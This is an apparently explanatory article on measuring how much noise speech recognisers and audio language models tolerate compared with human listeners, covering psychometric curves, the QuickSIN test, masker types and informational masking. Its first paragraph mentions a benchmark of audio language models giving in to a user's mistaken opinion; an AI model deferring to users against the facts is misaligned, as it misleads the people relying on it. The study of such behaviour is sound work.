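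Some papers don't report SNR only in decibels. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of how readily audio language models give in to a user's mistaken opinion, labels its three noise conditions 50, 100 and 200. It defines SNR as speech divided by noise, so a higher number should mean quieter noise, but the condition labelled 200 has the loudest noise. Readers can work out the conditions only because the paper also gives the noise levels as −10, 0 and +10 dB relative to the speech.

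### Counting the words

Clinicians usually score only the key words that carry the content, and ignore words such as "the" and "of". For a model, the tester first has to make spellings uniform. Otherwise a recogniser that writes "4" for "four" in "Peter got four large rings" will be marked wrong on a word it recognised correctly. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) measured how much such choices change scores. When they left punctuation in the reference text, two recognisers that never write punctuation lost about 10 percentage points of word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate). When they used a recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording as the reference, scores rose by about 2 points, because mistakes it repeated from that transcript counted as correct.

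Human answers need the same care. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, notes that correcting listeners' spelling, mostly of names such as "Fannie Mae", sometimes halves their error rate. Taking a majority vote among several listeners sometimes does the same by removing errors caused by lapses of attention, but the resulting error rate no longer describes any one person.

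Key-word scoring ignores added words, which is a drawback with recognisers that sometimes repeat a phrase over and over. Word accuracy does count added words, and in de Oliveira and colleagues' tests such loops took Whisper's score as low as −2061%. One score that low among 99 scores of 90% would bring the average down to about 68%. The researchers counted negative scores as zero, and mention the median as an alternative. It is probably best to fit the threshold to key words and report added words separately.

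### Fitting the curve

The proportion of words correct rises with SNR along an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. A common form is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−4s(SNR − SRT))),

where p is the proportion correct and s is the slope at the midpoint. With an SRT of −7 dB and a slope of 0.15 per dB, the score at −5 dB is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. Two decibels below the threshold it is about 0.23.

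The curve shows why an error rate at one noise level can mislead. Two recognisers with this slope might have thresholds of −7 dB and −4 dB. At +10 dB both get more than 99.9% of the words right, and at −15 dB both get less than 1%. At −5.5 dB the first gets 71% and the second 29%. The thresholds are always 3 dB apart, but a tester who picked a single noise level could report a gap anywhere from almost zero to 42 percentage points. A threshold in decibels also helps a developer judge whether a better model or a closer microphone is the cheaper fix, because halving the distance between a talker and a microphone in the open air raises the speech by about 6 dB.

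To fit the curve, the tester plays sentences at several levels and chooses the SRT and slope that make the observed counts most probable. With kᵢ words right out of nᵢ at level i, that means maximising

Σ [kᵢ ln pᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The precision of the threshold estimate depends on the number of words and the slope of the curve. Near the threshold, the standard error of a proportion from 100 independent words is 0.05, and dividing by a slope of 0.15 per dB gives about 0.33 dB. The 95% interval is then roughly ±0.65 dB. But words in a sentence are not independent, because a listener who catches the verb is more likely to catch the object. A safer interval comes from resampling whole sentences with replacement a thousand times, refitting the curve each time, and taking the middle 95% of the thresholds.

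The formula assumes that the score reaches 100% without noise, which is false for many models with an unfamiliar accent or language. It can also be false for people. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *How Noise and Language Proficiency Influence Speech Recognition by Individual Non-Native Listeners*, tested 60 native speakers of Chinese who had never lived in an English-speaking environment. Their scores in quiet ranged from 15% to 92%, so some could not have recognized half the words at any SNR. The study instead used the SNR at which each person's score fell to half their score in quiet. This threshold did not correlate with the score in quiet, so knowing the language and coping with noise appear to be separate abilities. For a model that makes many errors on clean speech, a tester can use the same kind of threshold and report it with the model's score on clean speech.

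### Adaptive tracks and fixed levels

Testing time with human listeners is limited, and sentences far above or below the threshold provide little information about it, so clinics adjust the level as they go. A simple rule lowers the SNR by 2 dB after a sentence in which the listener gets at least three of five words, and raises it by 2 dB otherwise. Starting from 0 dB, a listener might succeed at 0, −2, −4 and −6 dB, fail at −8, succeed at −6 and fail again at −8. The level is now varying around −7 dB, and the average of its turning points estimates the SRT. Testers aim at 50% because the curve is steepest there, so a small change in threshold changes the score most.

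For a model, fixed noise levels are usually better. Extra trials take little computing time, and a full set of levels also shows the slope and the best score, which an adaptive track barely samples. A tester can also remove differences between sentences by using the same one at every level, provided the model starts afresh each time, whereas a person would remember it. Failures unrelated to noise can also mislead an adaptive track. If a model occasionally refused to transcribe, the track would move towards easier levels and underestimate how much noise the model can tolerate.

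### The QuickSIN test

The Quick Speech-in-Noise test (QuickSIN) measures a threshold in about a minute without adaptation. For *Development of a Quick Speech-In-Noise Test*, Killion, Niquette and colleagues (2004) recorded a woman reading sentences against a babble of four talkers. Each list has six sentences, one each at 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and each sentence has five key words. In "The square peg will settle in the round hole", the key words are "square", "peg", "settle", "round" and "hole". The researchers discarded sentences whose scores varied widely between listeners and ended up with 12 equivalent lists.

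The scoring rule is

SNR loss = 25.5 − key words correct.

The 25.5 follows from the test's design. Each 5 dB step has five words, so each word counts for 1 dB. A listener who gets every word right down to 5 dB and none at 0 dB has 25 words correct and a threshold midway between those levels, at 2.5 dB, so the threshold is 27.5 minus the number of words correct. People with normal hearing have a threshold of about 2 dB on this test, and subtracting that from 27.5 gives 25.5. The same reasoning explains the rule for another clinical test, Words in Noise. *P300 as an index of speech-in-noise understanding in complex acoustic environments* gives that rule as 26 − 0.8 × words correct. The test starts at 24 dB and drops by 4 dB every five words, so each word counts for 0.8 dB, but its rule gives the threshold without subtracting the normal-hearing value.

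Here is an invented score sheet for a listener and a recogniser.

| SNR | Listener, words correct | Recogniser, words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 5 | 5 |
| 20 dB | 5 | 5 |
| 15 dB | 5 | 5 |
| 10 dB | 5 | 4 |
| 5 dB | 4 | 2 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 22 |
| Threshold (27.5 − total) | 2.5 dB | 5.5 dB |
| SNR loss (25.5 − total) | 0.5 dB | 3.5 dB |

Clinicians generally treat a loss of up to about 3 dB as normal or nearly normal and a loss of 3 to 7 dB as mild, so this recogniser would count as mildly impaired. One list is not enough to be sure, though, because Killion and colleagues put the 95% error of a single list at ±2.7 dB. Averaging four lists would halve that error. Losses also vary among people with normal hearing, ranging from −0.25 to 2.5 dB in *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults*.

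Malcolm Slaney and Matthew Fitzgerald gave the QuickSIN test to modern speech recognisers trained on millions of hours of audio. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that the recognisers ranged from normal to mildly impaired relative to people. An audiologist can understand that result immediately, unlike a word error rate on a benchmark.

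But QuickSIN was designed to find deficits, and it doesn't separate the best performers well. A perfect score of 30 gives a loss of −4.5 dB, whether a recogniser only just achieves it or could still recognise the sentences at −10 dB. Extending the series below 0 dB would fix that, though the norms for people would need extending too. The sentences come from a set of 720 that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 1969, according to training material from the equipment maker Interacoustics, so they may well be in a language model's training data.

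### How the gap with people closed

Lippmann found that people made far fewer errors than the recognisers of the 1990s. In one experiment he reviewed, people and machines transcribed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* mixed with the noise of a car at about 60 miles per hour. At an SNR of 10 dB, listeners got about 1% of the words wrong and a good recogniser got 12.8% wrong, even after adapting to a few seconds of the noise. Without that adaptation, machine error rates exceeded 40%. For spoken digits at 0 dB, the error rate was below 1% for people and 40% for the best adapted recogniser.

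Lippmann suspected that the machines' main weakness was in recognising the sounds themselves. People who heard nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" missed 2% of the inserted words. A recogniser tested on a different task with a similar vocabulary had an error rate of 17% when it had to treat every word as equally likely, and 3.6% when it had information about which words could follow which. The comparison is rough because the sentences differed, but it suggests that the machine relied heavily on predicting words.

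These experiments used fixed noise levels, and people made about as few errors at 10 dB as in quiet. The noise was never loud enough to find the human threshold, so Lippmann could show that the machines were more than ten times worse but not how many more decibels of noise people could tolerate.

By 2024, at least one system could match or beat people at recognizing speech in noise. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested native listeners of British English against Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and several versions of OpenAI's Whisper. The sentences were played in steady speech-shaped noise or pub noise at several SNRs, and the talker sometimes wore a cotton face mask. People beat every system except Whisper large-v3, which beat them in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. According to the University of Zurich news article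 *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Chodroff found this impressive because the sentences had no surrounding context and their words were hard to predict. OpenAI had trained Whisper large-v3 on more than 500 years of speech, while Meta had trained wav2vec 2.0 on 40 days.

### Whisper's threshold in English and German

Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, came closest to giving a recogniser a hearing test. They played Whisper models of different sizes the sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing problems, mixed with noise, and compared the models' SRTs with those of people. On unpredictable US-English sentences, with no echo and with speech and noise coming from the same direction, the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing impairment.

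Switching to German raised Whisper's threshold by 4.9 dB. On a curve with a slope of 0.15 per dB, that shift would lower a score of 50% to about 5%. Whisper was trained on far more English than German, which is the obvious explanation, but a threshold alone cannot confirm it.

Hoffner and colleagues also tested German in different rooms, with reverberation and noise from a particular place. In the reverberant rooms, Whisper's threshold was at least 5.9 dB worse than people's. If German accounts for 4.9 dB of the gap there too, the rooms account for about 1 dB. Some of that may come from listeners using the direction of the noise, which Whisper can't do because it has only one channel.

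They estimate from the language penalty that the same model can do better than people with normal hearing on US English without echo. This extrapolation seems to conflict with their own measurement of a mild impairment on unpredictable US-English sentences. Both can be true if the model does well on some English material and worse when the words are hard to predict from context. Patman and Chodroff's result, which used ordinary sentences without context, fits this explanation. For someone choosing a recogniser, the measured impairment deserves more weight than the estimate, at least for things like names and addresses that context does not predict.

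A later test of many languages seems to contradict the German result. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's report on recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, sorted recordings by estimated noise level and found no sign that noise harmed recognition more in languages with little training data. Even on the noisiest 1 to 5% of recordings, Meta's larger system got no more than 10% of characters wrong in any group of languages. But error rates that low fall on the flat upper part of the curve, where a shift of several decibels barely changes the score. The findings could also differ because the recognisers were different. Measuring SRTs with the same matrix test in a dozen languages would settle the question.

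### Results from 2026

De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe 30 noisy recordings, with signal-to-noise ratios between −2.5 and 10 dB, and gave the same recordings to seven recognisers. The table shows word accuracy (%) for the people and four of the recognisers.

| | Clean | Noisy | Best result after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 | 72.7 |
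| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1 | 70.2 | 81.1 |
| Nvidia's Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.8 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1 | 94.1 | 91.4 |

The systems score within four points of each other on clean speech but up to 37 points apart in noise. Parakeet lost only two points in noise that lowered people's scores by nearly ten. The people may have been at a disadvantage because they had to remember and type several loosely connected sentences at a time, from clips averaging 11 seconds, though they could pause and replay them. They missed 5% of the words even on clean recordings, so noise does not explain all of their errors.

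For the last column, the researchers ran the noisy recordings through five programs that remove noise. All five made the speech harder to recognise for people, Parakeet and the large Whisper models, but the two older recognisers did better on the cleaned recordings. A developer who puts a noise remover in front of a modern recogniser should therefore measure the threshold with and without it.

Audio language models do much worse when the noise is another voice and the task requires using what was said. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) built scenes in which a voice assistant needs a fact that someone mentions while another person is talking. They played 96 English scenes at seven levels, from +8 dB, where the voice mentioning the fact is louder, to −8 dB. Three hired listeners averaged 98.5% at +8 dB and 15.5% at −8 dB. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models at catching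 the fact, fell from 62.5% to 15.6%.

The model and the people look identical at −8 dB but are 36 points apart at +8 dB. At +8 dB the overheard voice has six times the power of the other voice, so Gemini's failures there have little to do with audibility. Gemini's curve is also much flatter than the human one and seems to level off well short of 100%. A single threshold would describe this model badly, so the whole curve is worth publishing in such cases.

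### Equal thresholds, different mistakes

Suppose a listener and a recogniser are both given the sentence "Nina wants seven heavy tables" in noise near the threshold. The listener writes "Nina ... seven ..." and leaves the rest blank. The recogniser writes "Nina wants some every Tuesday". Both get two of the five words right, and both have a word error rate of 60%, because missing words count the same as wrong ones. Over enough sentences like this, they would have the same SRT, even though only the listener's answer shows a reader that words were missed, and where.

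People and speech models make different errors in noise. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, as UZH reports, people tended to write grammatical fragments, while Whisper was more likely to produce a complete sentence and fill the gaps with wrong information. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. An Arabic study, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, measured the difference at SNRs from +10 to −10 dB. Sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19% of the words and added 6%, while Whisper left out 7% and added 19%.

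In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of divergence with second-language talkers. They tested whether a recogniser could replace human listeners in measuring how intelligible such talkers are. Of four systems, Whisper did at least as well as people, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, and the difference grew as the SNR fell. Whisper might therefore give a plausible overall score for a talker but poorly predict which words a human listener would miss.

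The design of a recogniser affects what kind of text it invents. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), masking 30% of the signal made Whisper-small add 51,797 words across the test set, and 86% of these insertions were loops. Whisper large-v3 added 10,365 words, and 35% of its insertions were loops. Wav2vec 2.0, which has no language model, mostly added phonetic garble and almost never looped. This suggests that the loops come from the part of the system that generates text, which continues from its own previous words when the audio contains no usable speech. Among newer recognisers built on language models, Qwen3 rarely looped, while about half of Granite-Speech's insertions were loops. Granite-Speech compresses the audio much more than Qwen3, but with so few models, compression is only one possible reason for the difference.

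Unlike loops, fluent false sentences are hard to spot. People can check a sample of transcripts against the recordings, but that is slow. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) compares automatic detectors on human-annotated Whisper large-v3 transcripts. Small classifiers that use text features did better than asking a language model to judge.

It helps to give the model a way to flag that it missed something. De Oliveira and colleagues told their listeners to mark speech they could not make out, but the recognisers did not have that option. Xiong and colleagues counted how often audio language models flagged that they had missed the fact they needed. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 did so in 42 to 56% of its misses, regardless of level. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 44% of its misses at +8 dB but only 6% at −8 dB, where it missed more. A voice assistant taking an order in a noisy kitchen may be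 more useful if it has a slightly worse threshold but asks the customer to repeat the order.

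## Telling apart the kinds of masking

Suppose that when someone else is talking, an audio language model needs the target speech to be 5 dB louder than people need it to be. The model may make poor use of the other talker's pauses, or it may pick up both talkers' words and answer with the wrong ones. Hearing scientists separate such causes by measuring the speech reception threshold with several maskers, each lacking some feature of competing speech.

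### A set of maskers

| Masker | What it keeps of a competing talker | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speech-shaped noise | Average spectrum | Gaps, voice, words |
| Noise with a speech envelope | Average spectrum, overall rise and fall in level | Voice, words, gaps that differ between frequencies |
| Babble of many talkers | Average spectrum, the sound of voices | Most gaps, most recognisable words |
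| Reversed speech | Average spectrum, pitch, pauses | Words, sharp onsets |
| Speech in an unknown language | Voice, natural rhythm, pauses | Familiar words |
| One intelligible talker of the other sex | Voice, words, gaps | Close similarity to the target's voice |
| One intelligible talker of the same sex | Everything | Nothing |

Most of these maskers are easy to make. Brungart, Chang and colleagues made noise with a speech envelope by taking the absolute value of a recorded phrase, smoothing it over 7.2 milliseconds and multiplying steady noise by the result (*Isolating the energetic component of speech-on-speech masking with ideal time-frequency segregation*, 2006). Testers can also download a ready-made set from the University of Oldenburg, announced in *Database of maskers with varying amounts of spectro-temporal speech features* (Ewert, 2016). The set has eight maskers, ranging from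 steady noise to a single talker, each in a male and a female version.

A recogniser can reproduce the human pattern across these eight. *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures* describes an earlier recogniser whose predictions of listeners' SRTs were off by 1.8 dB on average, compared with 5.6 to 12.5 dB for four established formulas. But its developers trained it on the same noise recordings they used in the test, so the result is little evidence of how a recogniser performs in noise it wasn't trained on.

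The maskers must have the same average spectrum, or differences in their effects will reflect which frequencies they cover. In *Read My Lips* (2026), a paper on combining audio with lip reading, replacing cafeteria babble with restaurant babble at a nominal −5 dB raised the word error rate on the noisy speech from 52.9% to above 90%. The restaurant recording had 69% of its energy between 300 and 3,400 Hz, where much of the information in speech lies, compared with 39% for the cafeteria recording.

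The number of voices in a babble also affects masking. Simpson and Cooke (2005), in *Consonant identification in N-talker babble is a nonmonotonic function of N*, kept the SNR fixed and varied the number of talkers. Listeners identified consonants least accurately with 6 to 128 talkers, and did better with fewer or more. When the masker was noise with only the babble's envelope, their scores fell gradually as the number of talkers rose. Fewer voices leave more gaps, and a huge crowd probably sounds more like steady noise than like speech.

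*Noises on*, a review of how the brain deals with noise, points out that reversing speech removes the words but also turns abrupt onsets and slow decays into slow rises and abrupt endings. This may partly explain why studies disagree about how much reversing a masker helps listeners. Several early studies found that it hardly helped, while later ones found improvements of more than 10 dB.

Masking speech in a language the listener doesn't know keeps the natural onsets of speech. *Do Age and Linguistic Status Alter the Effect of Sound Source Diffuseness* repeats a division of informational masking into competition for attention, interference from words the listener knows, and the mental load of dividing attention. Using an unknown language mainly removes the interference from known words. When testing a model, the tester has to check that the model doesn't know the language either, because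 a multilingual recogniser may accurately transcribe speech that human listeners cannot understand.

Even steady noise is not a pure energetic masker, because its level fluctuates at random. In *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations*, Osses and Varnet (2024) asked 12 people whether they heard "aba" or "ada" in noise. The researchers could predict the answers better than chance from the fluctuations, without knowing which word they had played. Listeners were apparently mistaking random bumps in the noise for parts of a consonant, an effect called modulation masking. In white noise, the fluctuations explained 8.1% of the responses. A tester should therefore give people and models the same noise samples, especially when comparing their answers item by item.

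### Glimpses and gaps

A voice that fluctuates leaves gaps in which a quieter voice shows through. To measure how much shows through, researchers divide the sound into cells, each covering a short time and a narrow band of frequencies, and count the cells in which the target is stronger than the masker by a set margin. These cells are the glimpses. Tang and Cooke, in *Glimpse-based metrics for predicting speech intelligibility in additive noise conditions*, give the formula as

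GP = (1 ÷ TF) × Σ H[S_f(t) > N_f(t) + α].

S_f(t) and N_f(t) are the levels of speech and noise in frequency band f at time t, and α is the margin, which they set to 3 dB. H is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all T time frames and F bands, so GP is the share of cells that are glimpses. The calculation needs separate recordings of the speech and the noise, which testers have if they mixed the two themselves.

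This invented example has three bands and four frames. The steady masker is at 60 dB in every cell. The interrupted masker alternates between 63 and 40 dB, which gives it almost exactly the same average power. Each number is the target's level minus the masker's, in decibels.

| Masker | Band | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | High | −10 | +2 | −12 | −5 |
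| Steady | Middle | +4 | −2 | +5 | −8 |
| Steady | Low | −1 | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| Interrupted | High | −13 | +22 | −15 | +15 |
| Interrupted | Middle | +1 | +18 | +2 | +12 |
| Interrupted | Low | −4 | +28 | −1 | +26 |

With the steady masker, four of the twelve cells exceed 3 dB, so GP is 0.33. With the interrupted masker, all six cells in frames 2 and 4 exceed 3 dB, so GP is 0.5, although the overall SNR is the same. Lowering the margin to 0 dB would raise these values to 0.5 and 0.67, so a glimpse proportion means little unless the margin is reported with it.

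People understand speech better when the noise has gaps. In an experiment by Brungart and colleagues, steady noise made short phrases inaudible below a signal-to-noise ratio of about −15 dB. When the noise had the envelope of speech, listeners still identified words more often than chance at −27 dB.

In *A glimpsing model of speech perception in noise*, Cooke (2006) tested whether glimpses contain enough information for recognition by adapting a recogniser to work from partial input and having it identify consonants in twelve masking conditions. The glimpses were sufficient, and the share of cells glimpsed predicted listeners' scores well. The recogniser matched listeners most closely at two quite different margins, around 8 dB and between −5 and −2 dB, so the results do not establish how clear a cell must be for a person to use it.

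The glimpse proportion predicts intelligibility less well across maskers than within one type. In one large set of listening tests, Tang and Cooke found that it correlated with listeners' scores at 0.84 for steady noise and 0.83 for a competing talker, but only 0.53 when they pooled the two. Even at equal intelligibility, the competing talker left more glimpses than the noise did. Many of the extra glimpses were probably too faint to help, rather than wasted through informational masking, which the measure cannot capture. A refined version that counted only high-energy glimpses reached a correlation of 0.87 on the pooled scores.

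### Two talkers and the Coordinate Response Measure

A listener's mistakes also help to separate the kinds of masking, provided the tester knows what the other talker said at each point. The Coordinate Response Measure (CRM) ensures this by giving every talker the same sentence frame, as in "Ready Baron go to blue five now". Each phrase contains one of eight call signs (such as "Baron" or "Ringo"), one of four colours and a number from one to eight. Four men and four women each recorded every combination, making 2,048 phrases in all. The listener hears two or more phrases at once, follows the one with "Baron" and picks its colour and number from a grid. A guess has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of getting both right.

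Suppose a listener gets 42 numbers wrong. Seven wrong numbers are available each time, so if the masker only covered the target's number, about six of the 42 answers would match the other talker's number by chance. If 38 match, the listener must have understood the other talker's number clearly and attributed it to the target, an error called an intrusion.

Brungart (2001), in *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of two simultaneous talkers*, used one competing phrase and varied its level and voice. Listeners did best when the competing talker was of the other sex, and worst when the same person spoke both phrases. When the target was quieter than the competing phrase (below 0 dB), scores generally levelled off instead of following the usual S-shaped curve, and in some cases they rose substantially as the target became quieter. Energetic masking can't explain this,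 since a quieter target leaves fewer glimpses. But listeners who know that the target is the quieter voice can use the difference in loudness to follow it, which they can't do when the levels are equal.

An adaptive track can give badly wrong results with two talkers. It depends on a lower SNR always being harder, but a curve that dips and recovers may cross 50% more than once. Testing at fixed SNRs on both sides of 0 dB would show the dip.

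Male and female voices also differ in several cues at once. In *Effects of fundamental frequency and vocal-tract length changes on attention*, Darwin, Brungart and Simpson (2003) changed pitch and vocal-tract length separately and then together, and the same manipulation would show which of the two a model relies on. A difference in sex between the target and a masker does not always help listeners. *Informational and energetic masking effects in the perception of multiple simultaneous talkers* (2001) reports that, with several competing talkers and target-to-masker ratios below 3 dB, listeners usually did worse when one masker differed in sex from the target than when none did.

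An audio language model can take the CRM much as a person does, if the prompt asks for the colour and number that follow "Baron". A plain speech recogniser can't be given that instruction. The tester can still check which colour and number follow "Baron" in its transcript, but a recogniser that transcribes both phrases correctly has not made an intrusion.

### What energetic masking alone would cost

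Brungart and colleagues went on to estimate how well people would do if energetic masking were their only problem. Their method, ideal time-frequency segregation, has three steps:

1. Split the target, the masker and the mixture into cells, using 128 frequency bands and overlapping frames of 20 milliseconds.
2. Keep the cells of the mixture in which the target exceeds the masker by a chosen margin, usually 0 dB, and silence the rest.
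3. Rebuild a sound from the remaining cells and play it to listeners.

The words the masker covered are still missing, but the second voice is gone, so almost nothing is left to confuse with the target.

The target and every masker were CRM phrases spoken by the same person at the same level. In the ordinary mixtures, listeners got both colour and number right in about 50% of trials with one competing phrase, 25% with two and 12% with three. After segregation they scored nearly 100% in all three conditions, so the target's words had been detectable in the ordinary mixtures too.

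The researchers then expressed the effect of informational masking in decibels. Raising the margin by 1 dB removes the same cells as making the masker 1 dB louder, so they raised it until scores fell to those for the ordinary mixture. They had to raise it by 22 to 25 dB with competing speech and by 3 to 5 dB with noise. They call the measure crude, but listeners' mistakes support it. Wrong answers were essentially random when listeners had too few glimpses, whereas in the ordinary mixtures virtually all of them matched the competing talker's words.

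Kidd and colleagues used the same processing when they ruled out energetic masking as the main cause of differences between maskers. A woman spoke the target sentence while two other people spoke sentences of the same form, and six listeners chose the target words from a grid. The thresholds below are in decibels relative to each competing talker.

| Competing talkers | Ordinary mixture | Glimpses only | Difference |
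|---|---|---|---|
| Two women | −0.4 | −30.6 | 30.2 |
| Two men | −21.8 | −28.7 | 6.9 |
| Two women, each word reversed | −17.1 | −29.6 | 12.5 |

Reversed speech is the odd case. Listeners hardly ever reported its words more often than chance, as expected for unintelligible words, yet it still raised their thresholds by 12.5 dB. A tester who counts only intrusions would therefore miss some of the informational masking. The six listeners also differed greatly, with thresholds for reversed speech from −9.5 to −21.6 dB, so whether a model appears better or worse than humans could depend on which listeners it is compared with.

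Both experiments used small sets of words. A couple of glimpses may be enough to tell "blue" from "red", but not to identify an unfamiliar surname, so energetic masking probably matters more in ordinary speech than it did in these experiments.

The method suits models well, but a model may fail on speech rebuilt from scattered cells because such speech resembles nothing in its training data. Testers can check for this by processing speech in steady noise the same way. This processing lowered people's thresholds by a few decibels, so if it raises a model's, the processing itself is impairing the model's performance.

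### Subtracting one threshold from another

Ideal segregation requires special processing, but a rougher estimate needs only SRTs for a few maskers. The table gives invented values in decibels for a person and a model, with one competing talker and maskers matched in spectrum and level.

| Masker | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | −7 | −5 |
| Noise with a speech envelope | −13 | −6 |
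| Reversed talker, same sex | −10 | −5 |
| Intelligible talker, other sex | −11 | −2 |
| Intelligible talker, same sex | −3 | −1 |

Replacing steady noise with a talker of the same sex raises both thresholds by 4 dB, so on those two rows alone the person and the model seem to have the same difficulty. The other rows show otherwise. The benefit from gaps is the threshold in steady noise minus the threshold in noise with a speech envelope:

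- Person: −7 − (−13) = 6 dB
- Model: −5 − (−6) = 1 dB

The informational cost is the threshold with the talker minus the threshold in noise with a speech envelope. For the same-sex talker it is

- Person: −3 − (−13) = 10 dB
- Model: −1 − (−6) = 5 dB

The person gains a lot from the gaps and loses even more to confusion, while the model gains almost nothing from the gaps and loses less to confusion. A talker of the other sex reduces informational masking to 2 dB for the person but only to 4 dB for the model, so the model makes little use of the difference between the voices. Playing the same-sex talker's speech backwards reduces the model's informational masking from 5 dB to 1 dB, which suggests that the masker's words cause most of it. The model's developer might start by training it on mixtures that contain fluctuating noise and voices of both sexes.

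These differences are less certain than the thresholds. If each threshold has a 95% interval of ±0.65 dB, as in the example with 100 words near the threshold, a difference between two independent thresholds has an interval of about ±0.9 dB. The model's 1 dB benefit from gaps is therefore barely distinguishable from zero.

The subtraction also assumes that noise with a speech envelope covers as much of the target as a real talker does. It probably covers more, because the noise rises and falls at all frequencies together, whereas a talker producing an "s" leaves the low frequencies free. If so, the true informational masking for the person is more than 10 dB. One could give each frequency band its own envelope, but Brungart and colleagues note that with more than a few bands the noise becomes intelligible speech. Part of the effect of talker sex could also be energetic, because similar voices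 may overlap more in frequency. Brungart, Chang and colleagues set out to measure this possibility in *Multitalker speech perception with ideal time-frequency segregation*.

Another assumption is that one decibel changes scores by the same amount with every masker. In Kidd and colleagues' experiment, scores rose by 6.3 percentage points per decibel with two women as maskers and by 3.2 to 4.2 points with the other pairs. The differences in threshold between maskers would therefore change if the tester defined the threshold as 80% correct instead of 50%. There is also a limit to how much maskers can raise people's thresholds, because once the target is the loudest voice, people can follow it by loudness alone.

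The masking that remains after the subtraction may have more than one cause. Kidd and Conroy (2023), in *Auditory Informational Masking*, describe informational masking as a broad label for many different listening situations. A model's "informational" masking may come partly from something with no human counterpart, such as training on speech with added noise but never with a second talker.

### Uncertainty inside a recogniser

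Bleeck (2026, *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*) tried to separate the two kinds of masking inside a recogniser without counting words. RAMPHO is a psychological model's name for a short-term store where the brain matches incoming sound to units of speech. Bleeck used wav2vec 2.0 as a stand-in for this store and treated the recogniser's uncertainty as a measure of a listener's mental load.

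For every 20 milliseconds of sound, Bleeck took wav2vec 2.0's character probabilities, left out the "blank", rescaled the other 31 to add up to 1, and computed their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

H, the entropy of the recogniser's character probabilities, is 0 bits when the recogniser gives one character all the probability and about 4.95 bits when all 31 characters are equally likely. The target was one English narrative. The maskers were an intelligible male talker, the same talker with the phase scrambled between 1 and 4 kHz, and steady speech-shaped noise.

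At 20 dB, the entropy was about 0.16 with the intelligible talker and 0.11 with steady noise. Scrambling the talker's phase lowered it to the steady-noise level. Bleeck concludes that the difference is pure informational masking, because the target is almost perfectly audible at 20 dB. At 0 dB, the entropy was instead lower with the intelligible talker (about 0.67) than with the scrambled one (about 0.85). He attributes this to scrambling having filled the gaps through which the recogniser could glimpse the target. He therefore suggests that hearing aids that make background speech unintelligible might help at high SNRs but do harm at low ones.

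The explanation for 0 dB fits how people use gaps, but entropy cannot establish it, because a recogniser that confidently transcribes the wrong talker also has low entropy. At 0 dB the competing talker is as strong as the target and dominates many frames, so the lower entropy could mean that wav2vec 2.0 was recognising more of the masker's speech. The worst kind of informational masking would then count as a success. Bleeck reports no error rates that could rule this out.

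The gap at 20 dB is also very small. If every frame were a choice between two characters, 0.11 bits would correspond to about 98.5% confidence in one of them and 0.16 bits to about 97.7%. An overall SNR of 20 dB also does not exclude energetic masking, since a loud vowel from the competing talker can still cover a faint consonant. Removing the blank is also a problem, because it gives frames where the recogniser is almost certain to write nothing as much influence on the average as frames with a clear letter. Even if the blank has a probability of 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% is rescaled to count as a full frame.

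The study had no listeners either, so it cannot show that entropy tracks their effort. In people, effort does not always rise and fall with errors. Brungart, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Interactions between listening effort and masker type* that listeners usually do better against one competing talker than against noise at the same SNR, but perhaps only by working harder. Wav2vec 2.0 is also an old recogniser, and de Oliveira and colleagues found that it copes with noise much less well than newer ones.

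Two changes would make the experiment much more informative. The first is to add reversed speech as a masker, because reversal removes the words but keeps most of the gaps, whereas phase scrambling alters both. The second is to have the recogniser transcribe CRM phrases. The tester could then sort its answers into correct words, intrusions and random errors, and check whether high entropy is associated with any of them.

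## Testing whether a model can follow one talker

When two people talk at once, a model asked to transcribe the speech could correctly report either talker. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, point out that earlier computer models recognised words as well as people did in many kinds of noise but not against a single competing talker, because the models had no cue for which talker to report. A test of attention therefore needs a cue that identifies the target talker.

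### Choosing a cue

| Cue | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice sample | Two seconds of the target talker saying something else | Recognise a voice across different words |
| Place | "The person on the left" | Use differences between channels |
| Described voice | "The woman" | Connect a description with the sound of a voice |
| Opening words | "The one who says 'Ready Baron'" | Find the words, then stay with that voice |
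| Topic | "The one talking about trains" | Understand both talkers well enough to choose |

A topic is the weakest of these cues for testing attention, because a model could transcribe both talkers and then sort the words by meaning, much as Cherry's listeners did with two passages on one tape. When there is only one channel, a voice sample is the strictest cue, because it gives no information about what the talker will say.

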